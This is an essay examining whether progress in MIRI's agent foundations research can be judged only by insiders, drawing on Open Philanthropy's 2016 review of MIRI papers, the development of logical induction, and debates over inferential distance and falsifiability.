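# Whether progress in foundational alignment theory is recognizable only by insiders

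## What is being judged, and who counts as an insider

Researchers in foundational alignment theory, also called agent foundations, look for precise, general accounts of how agents reason, make decisions and pursue goals, hoping to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, whether a person or a program. Most of the work is mathematics, and few people do it. They and their critics have long disagreed about how anyone could tell whether the field is making progress.

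A 2016 grant decision documented the disagreement. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, was considering funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with an agenda of this kind, and arranged for computer scientists to review some of its recent results. Before the reviews came in, MIRI told the funder that reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had much more back-and-forth with the researchers than their time allowed. MIRI said this would probably be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, Open Philanthropy reported in explaining its decision to recommend $500,000, well short of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

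If MIRI was right, the funder learned very little from the reviews, since they would have been much the same whether or not MIRI had made progress. But a group that had made no progress could have issued the same warning. How much weight the warning deserves depends on what the reviewers had to judge and how close they were to the work.

### The two organizations

By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of building such systems so that they pursue ends that are good for people. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. In 2023 it shifted its priority to policy and public communication, and at the end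 of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team left to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015, and it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

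### What agent foundations studies

MIRI's case for the research starts from a doubt about testing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, cited an experiment in which a search program had the task of making an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A far more capable system could surprise its makers far more badly, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of why a system should behave well outside its tests. The first step, they argued, is to state precisely what problem the system is meant to solve. (The label "Agent Foundations" came later. MIRI announced it in July 2016,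 in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to set this agenda apart from a second one.)

The part of the agenda that matters most for the dispute is what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design. It has four topics.

Epistemology, in this setting, is the study of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 mathematical theory of learning describes a predictor that receives a stream of bits from an environment, considers every computer program that might be producing them, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This predictor is outside the environment it predicts, but real reasoners are always part of theirs. For example, a computer that forecasts the temperature of its own server room heats the room while computing the forecast.

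Decision theory studies what it means to choose well, which gets hard when an agent's choice is logically tied to other things in the world. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It seems right for each copy to reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. But the program is deterministic, so at least one of the two choices it is weighing is logically impossible. Soares (2016) points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that making this reasoning precise requires a way to assign probabilities to both choices anyway.

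Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Some far-off digit of pi has a definite value, but someone who cannot compute it should think a 5 exactly as likely as a 3. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it in effect describes a reasoner who has already done every possible calculation. If a statement φ follows from the axioms, any assignment of probabilities that respects the logical relations between statements must set P(φ) = 1, and if the negation of φ follows, it must set P(φ) = 0.

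The last topic is reasoning about other agents, especially more capable ones. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they could conclude from the way it searched through possible games that it was trying to win. MIRI wanted a theory of when an AI system could have that kind of trust in a successor it had designed, or in a modified version of its own code.

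None of this was meant to produce a runnable program. Soares and Fallenstein compared their aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut should work. The idea looks obvious now, but in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, in an otherwise sophisticated essay, that no mere machine could play chess because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. If agent foundations succeeds in the way Shannon did, its best results may also look obvious once written down, and a reviewer who first sees them then could easily underrate them.

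### Inferential distance and legibility

Yudkowsky calls this obstacle inferential distance, meaning the number of reasoning steps and background ideas that a listener lacks and would need in order to follow a claim. The 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* describes a biologist who defends evolution to a physicist by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This persuades the physicist, who has absorbed the history of science that gives those words their force. Someone without that background finds the argument mildly interesting but far from decisive, and the biologist, who has gone back one step when several were needed, concludes that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky suggests an evolutionary reason why people misjudge the gap. In a band of 200 hunter-gatherers, everyone shares the same background, and whoever finds a new oasis need only say where it is. That reason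 is conjecture, but the everyday observation about failed explanations does not depend on it.

The example is a favorable one because the biologist is right. Someone with an elaborate but mistaken system is also many inferential steps away from every listener, and listeners will also fail to understand him. A long inferential distance can explain why a good argument failed to persuade, but it gives no reason to think the argument was good.

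Distance always depends on the listener, whereas legibility describes the result itself or how its authors present it. A result is legible if people without the insiders' background can check it or appreciate it. It can be legible in only one of these ways. For example, when a computer has checked a proof, a reader who doesn't know why the theorem matters can still be confident that it follows from its stated assumptions.

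### Three questions about one result

"Progress" can mean that a result is true, that it advances its subject, or that it helps make AI safe. These are separate questions, usually called correctness, significance and relevance. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, kept them apart in an email to MIRI that Soares later published. External reviewers would assess the quality of the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance in a deliberately narrow sense, such as whether they improved the understanding of reasoning under deductive limits. They would not assess whether the results reduced AI risk. Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, without judging the agenda itself, and then, separately, the extent to which more work of this kind would help with AI risk.

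Soares expected the answers to the two questions to differ. For the paper "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 45% chance that the advisers would rate it "good" on the agenda question and a 20% chance that they would do so on the risk question.

A companion paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", shows the divergence in practice. It concerns a forecaster who learns the outcome of each prediction after a delay that can be arbitrarily long. The delay stands in for computation, since some programs take far longer than others to finish. Scott Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor described an algorithm that converges to the best possible predictions on any subsequence of questions for which it has access to a forecaster who already makes them.

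One external reviewer found real gaps in the proof. At one step, the authors had applied a bound that holds for a fixed number to a random quantity. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. These were questions of correctness, which the reviewer could assess without having an opinion about AI.

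Significance was harder to judge. A second external reviewer thought the conclusions added very little to existing knowledge. Soares largely agreed, but said the work was interesting for another reason. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the delays paper gave a way to pick up statistical patterns among them. MIRI was surprised that the simple methods for these two jobs did not combine, and work on that problem led to logical induction. A specialist who judged the delays paper as a contribution to online learning (the study of prediction one step at a time) was unlikely to see this.

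When assessing relevance, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Soares replied that the adviser's first guess was plausible but not one of his own main concerns, and that a reason the adviser gave later in the review was closer to the real one.

### From insiders to laypeople

An insider has worked for years within a research agenda and shares its unwritten background. In 2016 that meant MIRI's researchers and perhaps a few collaborators. A near-outsider knows AI alignment well and has talked at length with insiders, but works on something else. Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy program officer who spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, was a near-outsider. The four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, were too, to varying degrees. Outside experts are specialists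 in an established field who do not know the agenda's background, such as the seven computer science professors and one graduate student who wrote the external reviews. Laypeople, including many potential donors to MIRI, have neither the expertise nor the background and must rely on what the others say.

Some people do not fit clearly into one of these groups. Christiano had worked with MIRI closely enough that Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. Soares predicted that the advisers other than Christiano would not feel they understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, which Open Philanthropy thought might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. He might also have stayed close to the work because he found it promising, and one adviser's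 opinion is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Closeness to an agenda is also different from competence. The reviewers of the delays paper knew online learning better than its authors did, and Soares admitted that the paper's notation was odd because "we aren't natives to this subfield". The insiders' advantage is even more doubtful when judging relevance, which depends partly on what future AI systems will be like. The advisers, two of whom worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Working on logical uncertainty for years does not obviously qualify someone to overrule them about deep learning.

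### A strong thesis, a weak thesis, and neither

The claim that insiders see what others miss has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that only insiders can recognize progress in agent foundations. Yudkowsky came close to this in an email he wrote before the review, which Soares published afterwards. He wrote that techniques that could really go into a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that any reviewer "who didn't spend five years struggling on the problem themselves" will think they could have come up with the techniques. This predicts that outsiders will undervalue a solution, which is a weaker claim than that they can never recognize one. But if it takes five years of work on the problem to appreciate a solution, a briefing won't be enough.

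According to the weak thesis, outsiders can recognize progress but need more time and help than ordinary peer review gives them. MIRI's public response to the reviews fit this thesis. MIRI (2016) suggested that if reviewers had missed the papers' importance, the exposition might have been weak, or the importance might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone, and that some of the disagreements would take a longer conversation to resolve. Soares guessed that an afternoon of talk about one paper would raise the advisers' view of its importance for AI risk "a bit, but not a ton". He also wrote that mathematical intuitions are very difficult to pass on, and hoped that a record of problems solved or not solved would in time let others judge those intuitions more objectively.

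Someone who denies both theses thinks that competent outsiders can already judge the work well enough from the papers and a reasonable amount of discussion, and that when it doesn't impress them, the most likely reason is that it isn't very impressive. They can hold this view even if laypeople can't follow the mathematics and reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Open Philanthropy leaned towards this view without quite adopting it. It remained unconvinced of the work's value after much effort to understand the case for it, but it called its assessment uncertain, partly because so few people were clearly qualified to make one.

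The three positions imply different effects from further conversation with insiders. If the weak thesis is right, a capable near-outsider who keeps talking to insiders should come to see at least some of the progress they see. If the strong thesis is right, talking should change little, because only years of work on the problems make the progress recognizable. If both are wrong, the near-outsider should learn most of what matters fairly early, and further conversation should not change the verdict much. The answer may also differ across the three questions about a result. The strong thesis is hard to believe about correctness, since someone unfamiliar with the agenda found the holes in the delays proof. It is most plausible about significance, since the value of one paper can lie in how it conflicts with another.

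## The case that outsiders cannot see the progress

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky argued that listeners who lack the background also judge the speaker differently. In the hunter-gatherer bands he described, a person who asserted something with no visible support was probably lying or foolish, and he thought that people still react that way. A claim that rests on a dozen unstated steps therefore sounds absurd, or like a mildly interesting remark that the speaker is oddly excited about. The speaker, meanwhile, imagines other minds as slightly altered copies of their own, and so explains too little. Telling listeners that they lack the background only makes the speaker seem condescending.

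MIRI was in that position in 2016, when it warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably not be impressed. If Yudkowsky is right, the warning would have sounded arrogant even if it was true. But he held the speaker responsible for starting from what the audience already accepts and laying out the path from there. Speakers who don't start far enough back, in his view, are only talking to themselves. This advice makes sense only if a patient speaker can make the audience understand. To argue that a diligent reviewer might still miss real progress, MIRI also needed a claim about what progress in its field looks like.

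### Progress that looks easy

Yudkowsky made that claim in the email that Soares later excerpted. He wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". His example starts with a joke about wanting to be able to turn an AI off while fearing for whoever has to hold the switch. The first advance is to notice that the joke contains an open problem, called utility indifference, of how to give an agent goals that leave it indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. Someone then has to solve the problem for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for whatever machine learning systems exist by then. Stuart Armstrong made the first proposal, and by Yudkowsky's account it completely failed. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a graduate student who has seen it knows not to build such a system before fixing the flaw.

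He also treated difficulty, usually a sign of good work, as a sign of confusion. When MIRI's current solution to a problem looks hard, he wrote, its researchers are "flailing around" and grasping at complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He said that only the simple core of a solution would carry over to a real AI. He compared this with Judea Pearl's work on causal models, which has a simple central concept but complicated proofs of Pearl's clever claims about it. If he is right, referees who reward difficulty would be most impressed by the least important papers.

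This view is coherent, but it removes one way for outsiders to check progress and doesn't replace it. A difficult proof is at least some evidence that its author did something others could not. If difficulty doesn't count, and a failed proposal can be a large advance, outsiders have little to go on except insiders' sense of which simple ideas matter.

In a 2018 research update, MIRI called this kind of progress deconfusion, meaning work that makes a subject clear enough to think about without running into contradictions. (The same update announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default.) Soares, who wrote the update, gave infinity as an example. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused by questions such as what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Soares was a lesser mathematician, but at twenty he didn't get confused by them, because Georg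 Cantor and others had worked out better concepts in the meantime.

The example is good evidence that conceptual clarity can be a real achievement, but it is a problem for the strong thesis that only insiders can recognize progress. Soares learned in an ordinary education what mathematicians had taken generations to work out, and any student can confirm the gain by finding that the old puzzles no longer confuse them. If deconfusion about agents works the same way, outsiders should be able to understand it too, at least once the insiders have finished.

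### Why the gap might be unusually wide

In the discussion under the 2016 post *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares gave three reasons to expect more inferential distance around MIRI's work than around other alignment research. MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade, enough time to reach conclusions through long chains of reasoning and to rule out the approaches a newcomer would suggest first. It chose topics it did not expect to appeal to academia or industry, often because they look intractable or unimportant by the usual standards. And it relied on unconventional intuitions about formal questions, which Soares regarded as its specialty.

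Soares defended the choice of topics in his replies to the reviewers. He suggested that some deep problems may be badly suited to standard methods rather than especially hard, and that MIRI's most interesting findings had come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". One of these findings used Löb's theorem, a result on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to show how two different programs could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable. Löb's theorem is not a normal tool in game theory, and a game theorist might well not have thought of using it.

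Each of the three reasons would widen the gap whether or not the work was good. A group can spend ten years on a wrong path, and a topic that looks unimportant to academics may be unimportant. Soares offered a track record in support of the intuitions. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been early to see alignment as a problem, so he argued that the same habits of thought might produce insights about its parts. Outsiders can assess that argument, and its weakness is that noticing a neglected problem and choosing the right mathematics for it are different skills.

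Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, offered another explanation of why many people don't "get" the field. Scientists start with an observed phenomenon and look for a theory whose predictions hold up, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and those theorems need not describe anything real. Altair is trying to understand something in the real world almost exclusively through mathematics, without yet knowing which mathematical objects are the right ones. Conversations go badly when people ask what experiments agent foundations researchers plan to do, because he finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. He wrote that powerful agents did not exist to study, and that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon he cared about. He thinks people already have the information they need, from the mathematics of computation and a lifetime among agents, but have yet to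 understand it. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 by thinking about what computing is, and who probably didn't need experiments to get unstuck.

If Altair is right, the work could disappoint both a scientist looking for predictions and a mathematician looking for deep theorems, for reasons unrelated to its quality. In a long comment under the essay, a self-described outsider to AI safety criticized the comparison with Turing. The commenter argued that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a tidy mathematical theory, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but forget the great majority that never did. The commenter added that finding out how far humans or AI models behave like agents at all requires data. Another reader replied that Galileo, Einstein and Turing had all reached foundational concepts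 largely by thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The commenter answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them against experiments and corrected them.

That answer fits Einstein better than Turing. Mathematicians accepted Turing's definition of computation partly because it picked out the same functions as the definition Alonzo Church had reached by a different approach. So a field between mathematics and science can have its own checks, but its practitioners have to be able to say what those checks are.

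### Two papers that solved half a problem each

The two 2016 papers on logical uncertainty are the best test of this claim because both the mathematics and the insiders' account of it are public.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of any true claim about a digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't meet this requirement right away. Requiring them to meet it eventually is not enough, because a reasoner could assign nonsense probabilities to a claim until it finished the calculation, then switch to the correct answer. The hard question is what makes probabilities reasonable before the calculation is finished.

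MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) named two requirements for reasoning under logical uncertainty. A reasoner should respect logical relations, so that if two claims can't both be true, the probabilities it gives them sum to at most 1, even before anyone can settle either claim. It should also learn from frequencies, for example by giving a probability of roughly 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7.

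Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, took on the logical relations. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability that a method assigns to the sentence φ after n rounds of work. Call a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quick if a program can write it out and reach the nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

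1. Mₙ(⊥) approaches 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. If each sentence in a quick list provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to a limit.
3. If there are three quick lists and, for every n, a proof exists that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Suppose one list is any quick list of theorems and the other two contain only contradictions. Only the theorem in each triple is true, so the third condition requires the sum of the three probabilities to approach 1. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the theorem's probability, Mₙ(φₙ), must approach 1. The method therefore has to start assigning high probability to theorems about as fast as a program can list them, even if their proofs get longer so quickly that nobody could find them in time.

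Garrabrant and colleagues showed that such a method exists. It draws programs at random, favoring short ones, and treats their output as claims about which sentences are true. It keeps a program's claims unless it can find a contradiction with the axioms or with claims it has already accepted. It does not count how often similar claims have been true before. For a digit of π too distant to compute, the method might not assign a 10% probability to a given value, and Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that they had no reason to expect that it would.

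The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), deals with frequencies. It uses a coin-flipping example to show why the usual way of scoring forecasters fails when the delays between a prediction and its result keep growing. One fair coin decides the first question, a second decides the next ten, a third the next hundred and a fourth the next thousand. The forecaster has to answer all of a coin's questions before learning how it landed.

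The right answer is always 50%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, a forecaster who gives that answer loses a quarter of a point on each question, or about 278 points over the first 1,111 questions. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses either nothing or a full point on each question. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111 points in total, far fewer than the forecaster. Each new coin decides more questions than all the earlier ones combined, so the gambler pulls ahead whenever a coin lands heads. An algorithm that follows whoever has the lowest total loss will therefore keep wrongly choosing the gambler, no matter how many coins are flipped.

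Their remedy was to compare forecasters only on questions spaced far enough apart that each result arrives before the next prediction. That leaves one question per coin, on which the gambler loses half a point on average and the honest forecaster a quarter, so the honest forecaster comes out ahead over time. But the algorithm judges forecasters by their records on particular sequences of questions, and it does not relate the probability of a sentence to the probability of its negation.

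Each method lacked what the other had, and the simple versions did not combine. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalled noticing in 2015 that an early frequency-learning algorithm did not obviously settle on a probability even for a single sentence. The logical approach needs probabilities to settle, because otherwise there are no final beliefs to be consistent. It is less clear how deep the conflict went. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in *Inductive Coherence* only that it was "not yet clear how to reconcile" the two frameworks. Soares later made a much stronger claim in the discussion of the fundraising post, saying that the obvious algorithm for either ability rules out the other.

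### One rule for both

Logical induction replaces the two requirements with the single requirement that nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner. Each probability is treated as a price, so on day n a share in the sentence φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars. The share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly outputs what it has proved. Traders buy and sell at each day's prices, using any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

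A hypothetical market lists two new sentences every day, "this program outputs 0 on input n" and "this program outputs 1 on input n", long before anyone could run the program that far, and prices both at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20. The program can't output both numbers, so the trader will owe at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. If the market repeats the mistake forever, a trader who keeps the outstanding bets small enough while waiting for the theorem prover to settle them can earn any amount. To avoid exploitation, the market must lower the two prices until they total about $1 or less. *Inductive Coherence* was about this kind of logical relation.

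If the same market sells shares in "this digit of π is a 7" for later and later digits, at 30 cents each, a second trader can profit by selling one share a day. The trader pays out a dollar one time in ten, so the average profit is 20 cents a share. At 4 cents, the trader would buy instead and make 6 cents a share on average. Only a price close to 10 cents leaves nothing to exploit, and 10% is the probability that a good frequency learner should give.

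It isn't obvious that unexploitable prices exist. A sentence can amount to "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents it is true and buyers profit; at 50 cents or above it is false and sellers profit. If a trader may switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price will stop the trading. Jessica Taylor was the first to suggest requiring that orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. With that restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues could combine all the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and compute prices that it could not exploit.

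Garrabrant and colleagues designed their logical induction algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten other properties follow. Philosophers and computer scientists had proposed many of these over the decades as marks of good reasoning. One is calibration: about 30% of the claims that a reasoner considers 30% likely should turn out true. Another is that a reasoner should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. They acknowledged that the algorithm is useless in practice, because it wastes computing power and comes with very weak guarantees about how soon its beliefs become good. Even so, a reader who knows nothing about MIRI can see that getting ten desirable properties from one simple rule is an accomplishment.

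### What a reviewer of one paper would miss

Soares was impressed by how Garrabrant got to the questions in the two earlier papers, and did not consider the proofs the achievement. The one about delays had taken less than a week. Garrabrant began by noticing that AIXI, an idealized agent built on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, fails at reasoning about itself in a way that has no easy fix. He then identified two abilities that AIXI might be missing, and saw that the straightforward ways of supplying them interfered with each other. Soares thought turning these ideas into theorems was the easy part, but that the reviewers had mostly judged the work by how hard that step was.

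A reviewer who read only one of the papers would almost certainly have missed this. *Asymptotic Convergence* mentions the logical approach in its discussion of related work as a different way to approach the same problems, but does not suggest that the two are hard to combine. *Inductive Coherence* mentions the difficulty in a single clause of its conclusion. The specialist who found that the delays paper added very little was right about that paper.

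But it doesn't take five years of struggle to see what was missing. MIRI explained it in plain English in a short blog post in April 2016. That explanation was not enough for one external reviewer who quoted from the post, though the reviewer's task was to assess one paper. Soares expected that Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, or someone of similar caliber would get at least a little excited on seeing both papers together. When the full result came out that September, Yuan (2016) introduced it to mathematicians in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Yuan had interned at MIRI, so this shows that someone close to MIRI could explain the result, not that a stranger would have appreciated it unaided. All of this fits the weak thesis much better than the strong one.

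Anyone who had only the two papers and MIRI's post was also missing the best evidence that the papers were leading to a result, however much background they shared with the researchers. Garrabrant had the idea about gamblers in February 2016 and worked out the core of the result with Taylor the same day. Two months later, MIRI's post still presented combining the two properties as an open problem. For much of that spring and summer, the researchers were unsure whether they wanted to make logical induction public at all.

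Logical induction fits Yudkowsky's description of a good idea. Once someone proposes prices that no trader can exploit, it seems natural that both kinds of pattern should follow, and a reader may well think "I could have thought of that". But people think the same about trivial ideas, so the reaction doesn't help to distinguish good ideas from trivial ones. A record from before the idea existed is more useful. In August 2015, Garrabrant publicly asked in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* whether any predictor could have both properties. By his own account, he had pursued that goal for roughly ten months when he found the answer, and before that he and others had spent about half a year repeatedly failing to get even the frequency property alone.

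So the idea was not obvious to the people looking for it. It is harder to say whether it would have been obvious to others, because almost nobody else was looking. Garrabrant met his first collaborator, Abram Demski, at a local discussion group, and Demski turned out to be nearly the only other person working on the problem. Parts of the solution were already in print. The philosopher Ian Hacking had called in 1967 for a weaker ban on exploitable beliefs, to suit reasoners who don't know every logical truth, and in 2012 Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a prediction market as a learning algorithm. A specialist in either area might have solved Garrabrant's problem quickly or got nowhere with it, but there is no record of anyone asking one to try.

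## The charge that this makes the work unfalsifiable

In the discussion under MIRI's fundraising post in autumn 2016, Gregory Lewis, who had been disappointed in MIRI's output since 2012, told Soares that MIRI might be "barking up the wrong tree" or, worse, not doing much good research. He wrote that either possibility explained that year's poor reviews much better than inferential distance did.

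Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had put in his 100 hours, and specialists had read the papers. If MIRI attributed the verdict to a lack of understanding, Lewis thought, it looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also thought that if MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey, it had little hope of convincing the wider AI community.

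Lewis was less troubled by doubts about the relevance of MIRI's work, because AI risk is obscure enough that he wanted people to try many approaches. He was more worried that the papers seemed unimpressive as research, and that he found little sign of academic endorsement, collaboration or interest from industry. Logical induction had come out a few weeks earlier to some excitement, but he noted that the people blogging about it were former staff or others close to MIRI. Soares had called unusual intuitions MIRI's specialty. Lewis answered that outsiders could not see their value until MIRI turned them into good papers or won the respect of others in the field.

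### Soares's replies

Soares blamed much of the trouble on himself. Dewey had begun by asking which specific failure an advanced AI would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, but he thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote up his understanding midway through, Soares found that Dewey's concepts were very different from the ones he thought he had explained. He wrote that he should have had Dewey spend much more time explaining the ideas back to him.

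Soares also thought the papers were a poor fit for external review. Beckstead had asked for MIRI's four most important results of 2015, and one of them was the conflict between the two approaches to logical uncertainty, rather than either paper by itself. To impress strangers, Soares might have chosen a paper by Andrew Critch on a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited computing power, and another on how agents can learn to predict each other. MIRI submitted the second, but it didn't meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria. Lewis thought the selection was a surprising mistake, since the technical quality of MIRI's work was one of the standard worries about it.

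These explanations are plausible, but not all of them are about inferential distance. A muddled explanation can confuse a listener who is only one inferential step away. If Soares explained the agenda badly, Dewey's doubts are weaker evidence about the agenda than Lewis supposed, and they don't support the idea that the agenda takes years to understand.

Soares then conceded that Lewis's skepticism was reasonable and that a donor who dislikes risk "is right to wait until we have clearer demonstrations of success". He added that even a bolder donor might sensibly stop giving after learning that MIRI and Dewey disagreed about something important. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the picture of a mystical tradition, because waiting for demonstrations makes sense only if outsiders can recognize them.

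Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more favorably. He lost, and Shulman had him give the money to MIRI. Lewis took the loss as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. But the result could not show whether his explanation or Soares's was right. Logical induction had appeared too late for the 2016 reviews, so the higher rating could have come from new work rather than a better understanding of the earlier work.

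### Three charges under one name

People who call the claim of progress unfalsifiable can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Critics who call the work unfalsifiable may mean that no observation could ever count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper had this fault in mind when he argued that a scientific theory must forbid something. It would have counted against Einstein's theory of gravity if starlight had not bent near the sun in 1919. Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychology, by contrast, could use the same feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. A critic who makes this charge has to show that insiders would claim progress whatever happened. MIRI's warning before the reviews gives the charge some support, but it only makes those reviews a poor test, and other tests could still count.

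Critics may instead mean that the claim is testable but that its defenders explain away every failure. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, pointed out that good scientists do this too. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. When Mercury also strayed, they made the same excuse and supposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. For Lakatos, such excuses are acceptable as long as they keep leading to new predictions, some of which come true. A research program is in decline when its defenders only explain away known failures.

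One disappointing review is too little to establish a decline of that kind, but Soares's reaction to it fits the pattern. He had not expected the other advisers to follow the reasoning behind the agenda, because he had hardly discussed it with them. Dewey's difficulties did surprise him, and he explained this failed expectation by concluding that the gap was wider than he had thought. To his credit, he also predicted that more and better communication would lead Open Philanthropy's staff to raise their estimate of how likely the work was to be important. Lewis had already said that more write-ups from MIRI probably wouldn't change his own mind.

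The complaint can also be about the judges. If the people who certify the progress are those who stayed in the field because they already approved of it, their agreement is weak evidence, even if they are all honest. A claim can meet Popper's and Lakatos's criteria and still have this problem. To support this charge, a critic needs to know who entered the field, who left and what they thought at the time. Lewis came near to making it when he discounted praise from people close to MIRI. The strong thesis is especially vulnerable to the charge because it holds that only people who have spent years on the problems can judge the progress.

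### Approval should rise with exposure

The appeal to inferential distance is falsifiable. If people miss the progress because they lack background, approval should rise with exposure, and rise most among those who come to understand the work best. Studying weak work should leave opinions about the same or lower them.

Testing this requires measuring understanding separately from agreement. Otherwise an insider can always reply that anyone still unconvinced has not yet understood. Dewey's write-up suggests a way to do this, because Soares could read it and see where Dewey was mistaken, whatever Dewey thought of the agenda's value. If an outsider can state MIRI's reasons in a form that its researchers accept as their own, the outsider has understood those reasons, even if he or she thinks they are bad.

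The prediction would fail if capable people passed that check and were no more impressed with the work than before. It would succeed if most of those who passed came to think better of the work, including people who were doubtful at first, while those who failed the check didn't change their opinion. Dewey's 100 hours are evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence if he and Soares spent many of those hours misunderstanding each other.

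Fixing the amount of study in advance also matters, because without a limit the answer can always be "not yet". That answer is sometimes right. One supporter who had talked with MIRI's researchers in moderate depth said they repeatedly failed to convey an idea, then succeeded more than a year later. The supporter still counted failed explanations as some evidence against MIRI, reasoning that natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

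Even a clear rise in approval with exposure could occur without anyone changing their mind, if the people who are unimpressed are more likely to leave. Suppose that the work is worthless and that a hundred capable people take it up, ten of whom like it from the start. A year later, nine of those ten are still studying it, along with nine of the ninety who were unimpressed. If nobody has changed their mind, a survey would show approval rising fivefold with exposure, from a tenth of newcomers to half of the people who have studied the work for a year.

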